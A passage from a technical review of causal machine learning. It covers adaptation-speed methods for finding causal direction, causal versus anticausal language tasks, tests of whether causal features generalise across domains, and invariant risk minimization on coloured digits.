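Bengio and colleagues explain the causal model's lead by counting parameters. After a change in P(X), the causal model has to relearn K − 1 probabilities (9 when K = 10), while the anticausal model has to relearn K² − 1 (99 when K = 10) because both of its factors change. The causal model's P(Y given X) already fits the new examples as well as it can, so the average gradient on its parameters is zero. The number of examples needed to learn a model tends to grow in proportion to its number of parameters, so the causal model should need fewer. Bengio and colleagues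 add that its advantage would be smaller if P(Y given X) had changed instead. For K = 10, it might then have to relearn 90 probabilities.

### Training a belief about the direction

To turn adaptation speed into a training signal, Bengio and colleagues add a **structural parameter** γ. The learner's belief in X → Y is p = 1/(1 + e^−γ), which starts at 0.5. In each episode, both models adapt to a new shift, and the learner multiplies together the probabilities that each model gives to the new examples as it adapts. If L(X → Y) and L(Y → X) are these two products, the loss is

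−log[p × L(X → Y) + (1 − p) × L(Y → X)].

Like the negative log marginal likelihood, −log₂ L is a code length, so the model that adapts faster gives the shorter description of the new data.

A gradient step on γ moves the belief towards the posterior probability of X → Y given the episode. If the belief starts at 0.5 and the causal model's log-likelihood is higher by 2, the posterior is 0.88, and a step of size 1 raises the belief to 0.59. In the experiments, each episode had 20 examples and two gradient steps, and the belief approached 1 within 500 episodes for both K = 10 and K = 100. Bengio and colleagues got similar results with small neural networks, with a nonlinear relation between continuous variables, and with linear Gaussian vectors. In all these tests, they changed only the distribution of the cause.

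They also state that the belief converges to 1 whenever the causal model has the higher log-likelihood on average. This is too strong, because an intermediate belief can give a lower average loss when the better model varies between episodes. If the causal model's log-likelihood is higher by 2 in 70% of episodes and lower by 2 in the rest, it is higher on average, but the average loss is smallest at a belief of about 0.76. So it matters what happens when some shifts affect the other mechanism.

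### Distance in place of parameter counts

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the parameter count is an incomplete explanation, since the usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They use a standard bound on the expected error after T steps:

expected error ≤ (δ/c + cB²) / (2√T).

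The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the model with its parameters averaged over the steps. The constant c sets the step size, B limits the size of the gradients, and δ is the squared distance between the old parameters and the nearest ones that fit the new distribution. B is the same for both models, so their bounds differ mainly because of δ. With the best c for each model, the number of steps that guarantees a given error is proportional to δ. In the simulations, δ correlated well with the error after 100 steps, although an upper bound can't prove that one model is faster than another.

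The models store probabilities as scores, which for a binary variable amount to log-odds. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of X given a value of Y are the log-odds of X plus a term that depends only on P(Y given X). A change in P(X) therefore shifts the log-odds of X given Y by the same amount for every value of Y. The causal model has to make this shift once, while the anticausal model has to make it for each of the K values of Y and also adjust P(Y). Le Priol and colleagues use this to prove that the anticausal model's starting distance is at least K times as large when the cause's distribution changes.

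The weather station example shows how the comparison depends on the shift. In the first invented country, half the stations are high. A high station is cold with probability 0.9, and a low station is cold with probability 0.2. The table gives the sum of squared changes in log-odds for each model.

| Change in the first country | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| The share of high stations falls from 50% to 20% | 1.92 | 4.59 |
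| Low stations are cold with probability 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| All stations are cold with probability 0.65 | 6.51 | 6.76 |
| All stations are cold with probability 0.9 | 12.84 | 10.57 |

In the second row, one causal parameter changes and all three anticausal parameters change, yet the anticausal model starts closer because its three changes are small. Le Priol and colleagues derive a general formula for this kind of shift, in which P(Y given X) changes for only one value of X. Under the formula, the two distances are on roughly the same scale, and in simulations the causal model had no significant advantage.

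The last two rows are shifts that make the effect independent of the cause, as if someone heated or cooled every station regardless of its altitude. The causal model then has to move all K rows of P(Y given X) to the new distribution. If that distribution is far from the old rows, the causal model has to cover the distance K times, while the anticausal model covers it only once, in P(Y). The anticausal model also has to make X independent of Y, a change whose size doesn't depend on the new distribution. The causal model therefore starts closer only if the new P(Y) falls within a certain range, which in the first country is a probability of cold between about 0.53 and 0.75.

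Le Priol and colleagues simulated 100 distributions with K = 20. The causal model adapted faster when the cause's distribution changed, and the anticausal model adapted faster when the effect's mechanism changed. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was faster on average over equal numbers of both shifts. For ten-dimensional Gaussian vectors, the causal model adapted slightly faster after a shift in the cause but no faster after a shift in the effect.

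So the original claim holds for shifts in the cause's distribution, but the broader claim that the causal model adapts fastest to any sparse shift is false. Even for shifts in the cause, the result depends on how the model's distribution is parameterized. For Gaussians, the proof that the causal model starts closer after such a shift holds for one choice of parameters, but not for the ones used in training.

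### A clue in the simulated data

Bengio and colleagues drew P(X) and each row of P(Y given X) from the uniform priors behind the K2 score. Under these priors, the variable with the more even distribution is more likely to be the effect. Guessing the direction this way is unreliable for binary variables, but Le Priol and colleagues report that it is wrong only 0.1% of the time when the variables have ten values. In the experiment with K = 10, the direction could therefore have been inferred from the training data before any shift. This may also be why the causal model learned the original distribution faster in one of Bengio and colleagues' tests.

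Le Priol and colleagues repeated their simulations with a score-equivalent prior, which removes this clue. The causal model then had only a slight lead after a shift in the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after a shift in the effect. Shifts in the effect produced errors about ten times as large as those from shifts in the cause. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of shift, these larger errors hid the causal model's small lead.

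Schwabe, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery*, tested the method of Bengio and colleagues and found that it is susceptible to two biases. One arises when the two variables differ in entropy. The other comes from how often interventions change each variable, since one variable's distribution may shift faster than the other's. ENCO, a later method in which the two factorizations don't compete directly, did not have this weakness. How fast each model adapts can therefore depend on features of the data that have little to do with the causal direction.

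### More variables and neural networks

*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a third variable, such as gender, that affects both the cause and the effect. The causal and anticausal models store this variable's distribution in the same way, so they adapt equally fast when only that distribution changes. The causal model adapted faster when the cause shifted, and the anticausal model was usually faster when the effect shifted. The pattern was the same when the starting distributions came from coloured images of digits and from census records. These data were used only to set the starting probabilities of small tables, so the experiments didn't test image classifiers.

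The original method becomes impractical for larger graphs because it models every possible set of causes for each variable. In *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019) instead use one small neural network per variable. They fit the networks to unshifted data under many randomly drawn graphs. After an unknown change to one variable, they guess that the worst-predicted variable is the one that changed, then score each graph by how well it predicts the other variables. The guess was right 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight. The method recovered most simulated graphs of up to 13 variables perfectly, but it made seven errors on the densest 13-variable graph and six on a published network of 11 proteins.

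These results support using sparse shifts to find a graph, including when nobody knows which variable changed. They aren't evidence about adaptation speed, because Ke and colleagues score the graphs without retraining the networks.

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of adaptation speed in larger causal graphs, in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*. They simulated graphs of 10 and 20 variables and again used one network per variable. In the causal version, each network took only its variable's direct causes as input. Other structured versions used the variable's direct effects, or both its direct causes and direct effects. In the unstructured versions, each network took all the other variables as input. After training, the researchers set one variable to random values and fine-tuned each version on a few examples.

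All the structured versions adapted considerably faster than the unstructured ones, but the causal version was only slightly faster than the other structured ones. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting each network's inputs. Even an unstructured version trained specifically to adapt quickly was slower than the structured ones. Another advantage of the causal version was that its updates were concentrated in the network for the changed variable, and its predictions of that variable's causes stayed reliable. Versions that used effects as inputs could predict those causes very badly.

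The comparison with the version that predicts each variable only from its effects is harder to interpret than in the two-variable tests. Reversing every arrow in a larger graph usually changes which independences the graph implies, so the reversed model may fit worse even before the shift. Scherrer and colleagues also gave the main causal version the true graph. A version that learned the graph from shifted data did equally well, but only with enough training data.

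Reusing old knowledge can also slow a learner down. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies when data from earlier environments help a learner in a new one. Some of its experiments show slow adaptation when no earlier mechanism matches the new one.

### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, which is the same for both models once they are fully trained. The learner of Bengio and colleagues finds the causal direction because a second training loop repeatedly shifts the distribution, lets both models adapt and favours the one that adapts faster. Ordinary training has no such loop, and data from many environments can't replace it by themselves, because the loss still doesn't measure how far the parameters would have to move after the next shift.

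The experiments also give the learner the right variables and a short list of ways to connect them. In one test, Bengio and colleagues instead mixed the cause and the effect through a rotation, and the learner used the adaptation loss to find an angle that separated them again. It had to find only that one number, whereas a network that learns from photographs has to find the variables from thousands of pixels.

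*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) claims that, in training without shifts, a neural network converges faster when it predicts the effect from the cause than when it predicts the cause from the effect. Even if this holds widely, the comparison is between two separate training runs, and a network trained to predict a disease from its symptoms can't switch to the easier direction. The entropy bias that Schwabe and colleagues found is also a reason to check whether the faster run was faster because it followed the causal direction or because its distribution was easier to learn.

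Developers could reward fast adaptation indirectly by training many models and keeping those that need the least fine-tuning. Scherrer and colleagues' results suggest that this would mostly select networks in which each part has few inputs, and would only slightly favour the causal direction.

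## Evidence from text corpora and real distribution shifts

Most of the tests so far used simulated data or pairs of variables whose causal direction was clear in advance. Records from translators, census offices and hospitals are a harder test because they were produced for other purposes. Researchers have used them to check whether the causal order gives the shorter description and whether predictors based on causes keep working in new places.

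### Labelling language tasks by what came first

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, classify language tasks by how people produced the data. If someone wrote the label after reading the input, as with the summary of an article, the input is the cause and predicting the label from it is causal learning. If the label came first, as a writer's personal attributes precede the text, the prediction runs from effect to cause and is anticausal learning. They count summarisation, parsing and information extraction as causal, and recognising a review's sentiment as anticausal.

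The same task can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the data were produced. For the question-answering data set SQuAD, annotators started from a piece of text and wrote a question about it, so finding the answer is anticausal. For Natural Questions, people answered existing search queries, so finding the answer is causal. Translation is causal when the input is the original text and anticausal when the input is itself a translation, and most training sets mix the two.

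The causal direction of some tasks is open to dispute. In sentiment analysis, a reviewer may form an opinion before writing, but a stranger may also read the review later and assign the sentiment. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) includes a later study that treats this direction as something to discover.

### Description lengths of translations

Jin and colleagues compared description lengths on pairs of original texts and their translations. They built six data sets from the European Parliament's proceedings and the news site Global Voices, using records of which text in each pair was the original.

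To measure a code length, they split each data set into ten blocks of increasing size. They encoded the first block with the same number of bits for every word. They encoded each later block with a model trained on all the blocks before it, so a relation that is easy to learn gives a short code. They used translation models to encode one language given the other, and language models to encode each language alone. The table gives the results in thousands of bits.

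| Original → translation | Translation given original | Original given translation | Total, original first | Total, translation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 2,034 | 2,321 | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish → English | 3,290 | 3,534 | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English → French | 504 | 536 | 524 | 590 |
| French → English | 705 | 681 | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish → French | 701 | 756 | 759 | 811 |
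| French → Spanish | 665 | 707 | 721 | 761 |

The causal order gives a description that is 5% to 14% shorter in five of the six data sets and 8% longer in the sixth. Jin and colleagues suggest that the exception may be due to the small sample, or to grammar and meaning that both texts share. They know of no established way to test such differences for statistical significance.

A more serious problem is that the totals add unconditional and conditional code lengths that are not on the same scale. The English originals in the first row take 46,540 bits for about 81,000 sentences, or roughly half a bit per sentence, which is far too little for ordinary prose. The Spanish translations take 1.3 bits per sentence on their own but 25 bits per sentence when the English is known. Knowing the original can't make a translation much harder to describe, because a code can ignore the original. The conditional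 code lengths make up almost all of the totals.

This could create a difference where none exists. If translators write more predictable prose than the original authors, a translation takes few bits to describe given its original. With correctly measured code lengths, the original alone would take more bits than the translation alone, which would offset this. Here that offset nearly vanishes because the code lengths for single languages are so small.

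Comparing the two data sets for each language pair at least controls for differences between the languages. For English and Spanish, and for Spanish and French, the translation is easier to predict from the original than the reverse, whichever language came first. For English and French, the French text is easier to predict in both data sets, so the difference depends on the language rather than on which text is the original. Two of the three pairs therefore agree with the principle.

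### Gains from unlabelled data and from new domains

Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled inputs to a small labelled sample. The learner can use these inputs to estimate P(input), but if the input causes the label, P(input) should contain no information about P(label given input). Jin and colleagues therefore expected gains mainly on anticausal tasks, where the label causes the input.

The first experiment used an artificial cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The researchers added noise to the text chosen as the effect, masking, inserting and reordering words. Extra training on unlabelled data raised the translation score by 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and by 38 points in the anticausal one. But this extra training consisted of removing noise from text, which is also much of what the anticausal task required, so the experiment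 favoured the anticausal direction.

Published results are a fairer test. Jin and colleagues collected 55 on causal tasks and 50 on anticausal tasks, each with a comparable baseline that used only labelled data. They also collected results on domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of text learns from a few labelled examples of another.

| | Causal tasks: mean gain (standard deviation) | Anticausal tasks: mean gain (standard deviation) | p-value |
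|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (4.23), 55 results | 1.70 (2.05), 50 results | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 (6.57), 22 results | 1.26 (1.79), 11 results | 0.023 |

Both differences go the way Jin and colleagues predicted. The average gain from unlabelled data on causal tasks is almost zero, but in individual results it often helped or hurt by several points. The test also treats all results as independent, although some share a task or a method. The two groups of tasks differ in more than causal direction, since causal tasks such as parsing and summarisation have complicated outputs, while sentiment analysis, an anticausal task, has a few categories. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection and the uneven amount of research on different tasks may have exaggerated the contrast.

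The domain-adaptation result is harder to interpret. The argument is that adaptation should work better when P(label given input) stays the same across domains. But the gain is measured against a model that has not adapted, and an invariant mechanism should help that model too, so one could equally have predicted that adaptation would add little on causal tasks.

### Predictors restricted to causal features

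In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether causal predictors keep their accuracy in new domains, using 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks with data from surveys, hospitals and schools. Each task divides naturally into domains, such as regions of the United States for predicting income. They trained models in some domains and measured accuracy in another.

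For every task, they sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The "arguably causal" features included these, along with features that plausibly affect the label and features where influence may run both ways. In five tasks they also identified anticausal features, which the label almost certainly affects.

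For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal. The strict rule left only four of 25 features for diabetes and five of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and models that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label. Using only causal features also gave no advantage in keeping accuracy from falling between domains. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks and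 clearly smaller with only causal features in one, where the causal model always predicted the more common label.

Nastl and Hardt then tested this result by removing causal features one at a time, adding single features to the wider set, and trying 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these variations beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where some subsets did better without the feature for the skill being tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support using only causal features. Training methods that search for invariant relations did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

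They regard the theory as sound but its assumptions as unrealistic for data of this kind. Under the theory, a predictor that uses all direct causes of the label has the smallest worst-case error when the label's mechanism stays fixed and the other variables can change without limit. Real data can violate these assumptions in several ways.

### Missing causes

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks. The table gives average accuracy in the new domain, in per cent. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and the perceptron is a plain neural network. Group DRO minimises the largest error across groups, while IRM and REx search for relations that hold in every training domain.

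| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Moving from the causal to the arguably causal set raises accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Adding all the other features changes accuracy by less than 2 points, and slightly lowers it for three of the five methods. Causal features therefore seem to do poorly largely because the strict rule excluded many probable causes. Some of the features it excluded are probably effects of the label, so the wider set isn't purely causal either. These averages come from five random settings per method, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned their models and kept the best, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little.

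Other causes are missing because nobody recorded them. Reddy and colleagues argue that non-causal features can become useful when the distribution of a hidden common cause shifts. Suppose a low-income household needs food aid with probability 0.8 where living costs are high and 0.4 where they are low. If costs are high in three quarters of one region and one quarter of another, a low-income household needs aid with probability 0.7 in the first region and 0.5 in the second. The relation between income and need therefore differs between the regions, even though income is a real cause of need.

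If we also know the household's rent, and rent has no effect on need but reveals local living costs exactly, then the probability of need given income and rent is 0.8 or 0.4 in both regions. Adding a non-causal feature has made the prediction invariant. Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where stand-ins for the hidden cause reduced the error. They also cite an empirical analysis by Liu and colleagues, who recommend collecting extra features that make P(label given features) more stable.

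### Effects that stay useful

In Nastl and Hardt's tests, the anticausal features alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Bayes' rule offers an explanation. If C is the cause, Y the label and E an effect of Y alone, then

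P(Y given C, E) is proportional to P(Y given C) × P(E given Y).

Both factors on the right are mechanisms, and P(C) doesn't appear, so a predictor that uses both the cause and the effect stays correct if only P(C) shifts.

Suppose the probability of diabetes is 0.20 in a high-risk group and 0.05 in a low-risk group, and the probability of high blood pressure is 0.7 with diabetes and 0.3 without. Among people with high blood pressure, the probability of diabetes is then 0.37 in the high-risk group and 0.11 in the low-risk group, however large the groups are. If a person's risk group is unknown, the probability is 0.25 when half the population is at high risk and 0.14 when a tenth is. High blood pressure, an effect of diabetes, is therefore a spurious feature when used alone but becomes invariant when combined with the risk group, a cause of diabetes. Dropping blood pressure from a model that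 includes the risk group would discard information without making the model more stable.

### Mislabelled features and unstable causes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, many of the features whose relation to the label shifted most were classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly shifted at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or there were hidden common causes.

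The relation between one cause and the label can also shift because another cause has become more common, just as the relation between altitude and temperature depends partly on latitude. Or the mechanism itself may differ. For example, race may not affect pay equally in every region. Nastl and Hardt favour this last explanation. They point out that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California, and that social scientists expect such variation.

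Given the robustness checks, single labelling errors can't explain the result, but errors in many labels at once might. One small comparison suggests that the labels carry some information about stability. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), a study of a rule-based classifier, reports that a version designed to seek invariant relations selected more causal features than the ordinary version on four of six real data sets. The ordinary version selected more causal features than chance on only two, so fitting the training data did little to favour them.

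### How large a shift has to be

A feature with an unstable relation to the label can still be worth using. Let the label be x + s × r plus noise of variance 1, where x and r are independent with variance 1, and let s be 1 in the training data. A model with both features learns to predict x + r, and a model with x alone predicts x. In a new domain their squared errors are

1 + (s − 1)² with both features, and 1 + s² with x alone.

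The model with both features has the lower error as long as s is above ½, meaning the relation has kept more than half its strength. If s falls to 0.7, its error is 1.09, and the error of the model without r is 1.49. If the relation reverses and s is −1, the errors are 5 and 2, respectively.

Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation of this form with s set to 1 and −1 and found the same reversal. They call r non-causal, although their equation computes the label from it. The simulation therefore shows the harm of relying on an unstable feature, whether or not that feature is a cause. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly look for benchmarks in which spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. They find that in such benchmarks, high accuracy in the training domain no longer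 reliably predicts high accuracy in the new one.

Nastl and Hardt also consider mild shifts a likely explanation. If two regions contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and P(label given features) is the same, the best predictor in one region is also the best in the other. Using all the features then doesn't put a flexible model at a disadvantage. This explanation fits the surveys better than it would fit a hospital that replaces its record system, a case where they expect causal methods to help.

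### Causal guidance without dropping features

Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for causal information in *CAFE*. Their system builds new features from old ones, for example by multiplying two columns. It first estimates a causal graph and sorts the features into direct causes of the label, indirect causes and all others. Three learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how. The agents receive a reward for better predictions and a bonus for using causes.

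The causally guided system was tested on American census data with three natural distribution shifts. The table gives the F1 score before and after each shift. GRFG is a similar system without causal guidance.

| Shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 | 0.812 → 0.633 | 0.799 → 0.737 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 | 0.750 → 0.392 | 0.804 → 0.765 |
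| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 | 0.757 → 0.371 | 0.789 → 0.721 |

CAFE lost 5% to 9% of its score, the original features 13% to 18%, and GRFG 22% to 51%. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt, because CAFE can keep the non-causal features. It uses the estimated graph to guide its search and can override the graph when predictions get worse.

Whether causal knowledge produced the advantage is less clear. The algorithm that estimates the graph assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes, and it puts the label's effects in the same group as irrelevant features. On ordinary benchmarks, Malarkkan and colleagues found that the causal groups gained 5% to 12% over random groups of the same size, while groups based on correlation gained 2% to 6%. So the graph contained useful information, but this comparison doesn't show that the information explains the smaller losses in Ohio and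 Texas.

Malarkkan and colleagues also created artificial shifts by multiplying the features by random factors or adding random noise. At the highest intensity, CAFE's score fell by 22% and GRFG's by 59%. They describe these shifts as preserving the mechanisms, and they set a limit on how far P(label given its causes) could change. But their formulas alter only the features. Adding noise to someone's recorded age doesn't alter that person's income, so the procedure resembles measurement error more than a change in the population. Resistance to measurement error is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model relies on invariant mechanisms.

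Two further tests are consistent with the explanations for Nastl and Hardt's result. In data with a known causal structure, removing one true cause left CAFE 4.3% ahead of GRFG, and removing three left it 1.2% ahead. When Malarkkan and colleagues strongly changed the mechanism that generates the label, CAFE's advantage disappeared.

### Whether real shifts are sparse

Reddy and colleagues used mutual information with the domain to measure how much each part of the joint distribution differs between domains in their eight tasks. They found shifts in P(features), P(label), P(features given label) and P(label given features) in every task, and they take this as a sign that hidden common causes also shift.

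Reddy and colleagues' figures for P(label given features) can't be right. Seven of the eight lie between 1.9 and 2.1, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information. Their other figures give a more plausible value. The total information that the features and label together carry about the domain is the same whichever we count first, so the shifts in P(features) and P(label given features) must add up to the same total as the shifts in P(label) and P(features given label). For income, this gives 0.075 + 0.168 − 0.147, or about 0.10, instead of the reported 2.06.

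The same calculation gives values from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health coverage. In five of the eight tasks, P(label given features) shifted less than P(features). These values are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, but they suggest that the relation between label and features often changes modestly and sometimes changes a lot.

Shifts in all four distributions don't prove there is a hidden common cause either. All four differ between the second and third invented countries, where both mechanisms change and there is no hidden cause.

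We also can't tell from these measurements whether the shifts are sparse. P(features) combines the mechanisms of every feature in the data, so it changes if one mechanism shifts or if 20 do. Counting the shifted mechanisms would require a causal graph of the whole survey and a separate test of each mechanism. Perry and colleagues did such a count for their protein data and found that most of the mechanisms had changed between conditions.

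## The shortest joint description and the simplest predictor of a label

The models in the survey tests had to predict one label, whereas the shortest-description postulate concerns the joint distribution of all the variables. A short joint description separately describes each mechanism that generates the data. A classifier only has to predict the label, so any feature that helps on the training data is worth using, whichever mechanism produced it.

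### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, drew the distinction between causal and anticausal learning that Jin and colleagues later applied to language tasks. If the input causes the label, P(label given input) is itself a mechanism, and a change in P(input) gives no reason to expect it to change. If the label causes the input, the mechanisms are P(label) and P(input given label), and a classifier needs a mixture of the two:

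P(label given input) = P(label) × P(input given label) / P(input).

A change in either mechanism can therefore change the best classifier, just as P(high given cold) differed between the two invented countries because one had fewer high stations. With several inputs, the best classifier depends on more mechanisms, and a change in any of them can change it.

The prediction about unlabelled data that Jin and colleagues tested also comes from this paper. When the label is the cause, P(input) depends on the same two mechanisms as P(label given input). In the earlier example with two Gaussians, let the binary variable be the label. We can estimate the positions and widths of the humps from a large unlabelled sample, and these determine the midpoint and steepness of the classifier. One labelled example near the top of a hump is then almost enough to identify which hump belongs to which label. In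 the threshold example, where an alarm goes off above a certain temperature, the input causes the label. We could learn nothing about the threshold from a million temperature readings without the state of the alarm.

Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the usual justifications for learning from unlabelled data already assume a link between P(input) and P(label given input). One justification is that points in the same cluster share a label, and another is that the boundary between labels runs through a region with few points.

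They tested the prediction on published results. Before analysing a collection of 31 regression data sets, they used their own judgment to identify seven in which the target causes some of the inputs and nine in which the inputs cause the target. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven of the first group (p = 0.0156, the smallest possible value for seven data sets) but usually helped little in the other nine (p = 0.65). Two collections of classification results were also consistent with the prediction, although one contained only one data set in which the inputs cause the target and the other only three.

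A rule fitted to a limited sample may need adjusting in a new environment even when P(label given input) stays the same, because fitting to limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were common.

The causal direction of image tasks is as open to dispute as that of sentiment analysis. Schölkopf and colleagues classify handwritten digit recognition as anticausal, because the intention to write a 7 produces the image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which a fictional student argues that most image classification is causal, because people looked at the pictures and then wrote down the labels. This argument would not apply to an X-ray whose label is the result of a biopsy.

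### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a data set in which a classifier can predict the label from either an invariant feature, shape, or a spurious one, colour. They gave each image of a handwritten digit a label of 0 if the digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9, then flipped 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, with an error rate that differs between environments. Shape therefore causes the label, which causes the colour.

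| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Label matches both, when shape and colour agree | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| Label matches colour, when shape and colour disagree | 75% | 57% | 4% |

The top two rows describe mechanisms, only one of which changes. A classifier that uses both features needs the bottom two rows, and both of those change.

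Suppose each training environment has 10,000 images, and treat shape and colour as two binary variables. Storing a separate colour mechanism for each environment shortens the description of the colours by about 290 bits and adds about 7 bits for the extra number. A second shape mechanism would also add about 7 bits but would typically save less than one bit. The shortest joint code therefore stores the shape mechanism once and the colour mechanism twice, which correctly separates the mechanism that stays the same from the one that changes.

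Now build a classifier from the pooled training data. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images and shape in 75%. Given the label, shape and colour are independent, so by Bayes' rule each feature contributes its own log-odds:

colour: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and shape: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

When the two features disagree, the classifier always predicts the label that colour indicates, so it is right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Replacing the pooled colour mechanism with either of the two stored ones would not help, because their weights, 2.20 and 1.39, both exceed the other feature's weight of 1.10.

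This classifier is generative, since it learns P(features given label) and then applies Bayes' rule, but learning P(label given features) directly also produces a predictor that follows colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to the same two binary features and minimises the squared error on the pooled data. The resulting predictor follows colour with a confidence of 94% when shape agrees with colour and 65% when it doesn't, and it is wrong on 90% of the test images.

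The following table gives the average number of bits needed to encode a label once the receiver knows the features. All three predictors come from the pooled training data.

| Features used | Bits per label, training | Accuracy, training | Bits per label, test | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 75% | 0.81 | 75% |
| Colour | 0.61 | 85% | 2.49 | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 0.51 | 85% | 1.99 | 10% |

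For 20,000 training labels, using both colour and shape saves 6,000 bits compared with using shape alone. A preference for short descriptions would therefore favour the shape-only predictor only if leaving out colour shortened the program by more than 6,000 bits. That is implausible, because a very short program can detect whether an image is red or green. If anything, the preference would lead to leaving out shape, because adding shape to colour saves only about 2,000 bits, and a shape-recognition program longer than that would make the total description longer.

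Trained networks give results much like the calculated ones. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the pooled images, the networks' accuracy averaged 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment.

### Discarding or re-estimating what changes

The joint code shows that the colour mechanism differs between environments. To get an invariant classifier from it, we also have to decide how to handle that difference in a new environment, and compression doesn't determine that choice.

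The cautious choice is to discard colour and predict from shape alone, which gives 75% accuracy in every environment. We could instead keep colour and re-estimate its mechanism in the new environment. Colour now agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so predicting the opposite of what it indicates is right for 90% of the images.

Re-estimating q, the probability that colour agrees with the label, doesn't require new labels. Colour agrees with shape with probability 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), which we can measure from unlabelled images. In the test environment it is 30%, so q is 0.10. A thousand images would give q with a standard error of about three percentage points. This works because colour is an effect of the label, the case in which unlabelled data should help. It also relies on shape still agreeing with the label 75% of the time, and on colour and shape being independent given the label.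 *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier: Using Invariant Predictions to Harness Spurious Features* (2023) is about this option.

Discarding every feature whose relation to the label changes can also be a mistake. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version of the coloured digits in which colour directly affects the label, by an amount that varies between environments, so a classifier that ignores colour loses information. The paper's method, which models the environment explicitly, came closest to the best possible accuracy both in this version and in one where colour has no effect on the label.

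### Invariant risk minimization

Discarding colour is easy when someone has already separated it from shape, but a network receives pixels and has to find the features itself. Arjovsky and colleagues propose **invariant risk minimization** (IRM in the survey comparison), which searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

With labels of −1 and 1 and squared error as the loss, the best prediction from shape is ±0.5 in both training environments, so shape passes the test. Colour fails because its best prediction is ±0.8 in one environment and ±0.6 in the other.

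An exact search would have to solve one optimisation problem inside another, so in practice IRM uses a penalty. It multiplies the output of a predictor Φ by a number w and minimises

the sum over environments of error(Φ) + λ × [slope of error(w × Φ) at w = 1]².

The slope is zero if rescaling the output slightly would not reduce the error in that environment. A predictor that outputs ±0.7 according to colour would have less error if scaled up in one training environment and down in the other, so it is penalised in both. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

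With this penalty, average test accuracy rose from 17.1% to 66.9%, while training accuracy fell to 70.8%. Networks trained only on greyscale images reached 73.0% at test, and a classifier that used only shape could reach at most 75%. IRM gives up training accuracy for invariance, whereas a preference for simple functions would not do so here. IRM also requires a record of which environment each training image came from.

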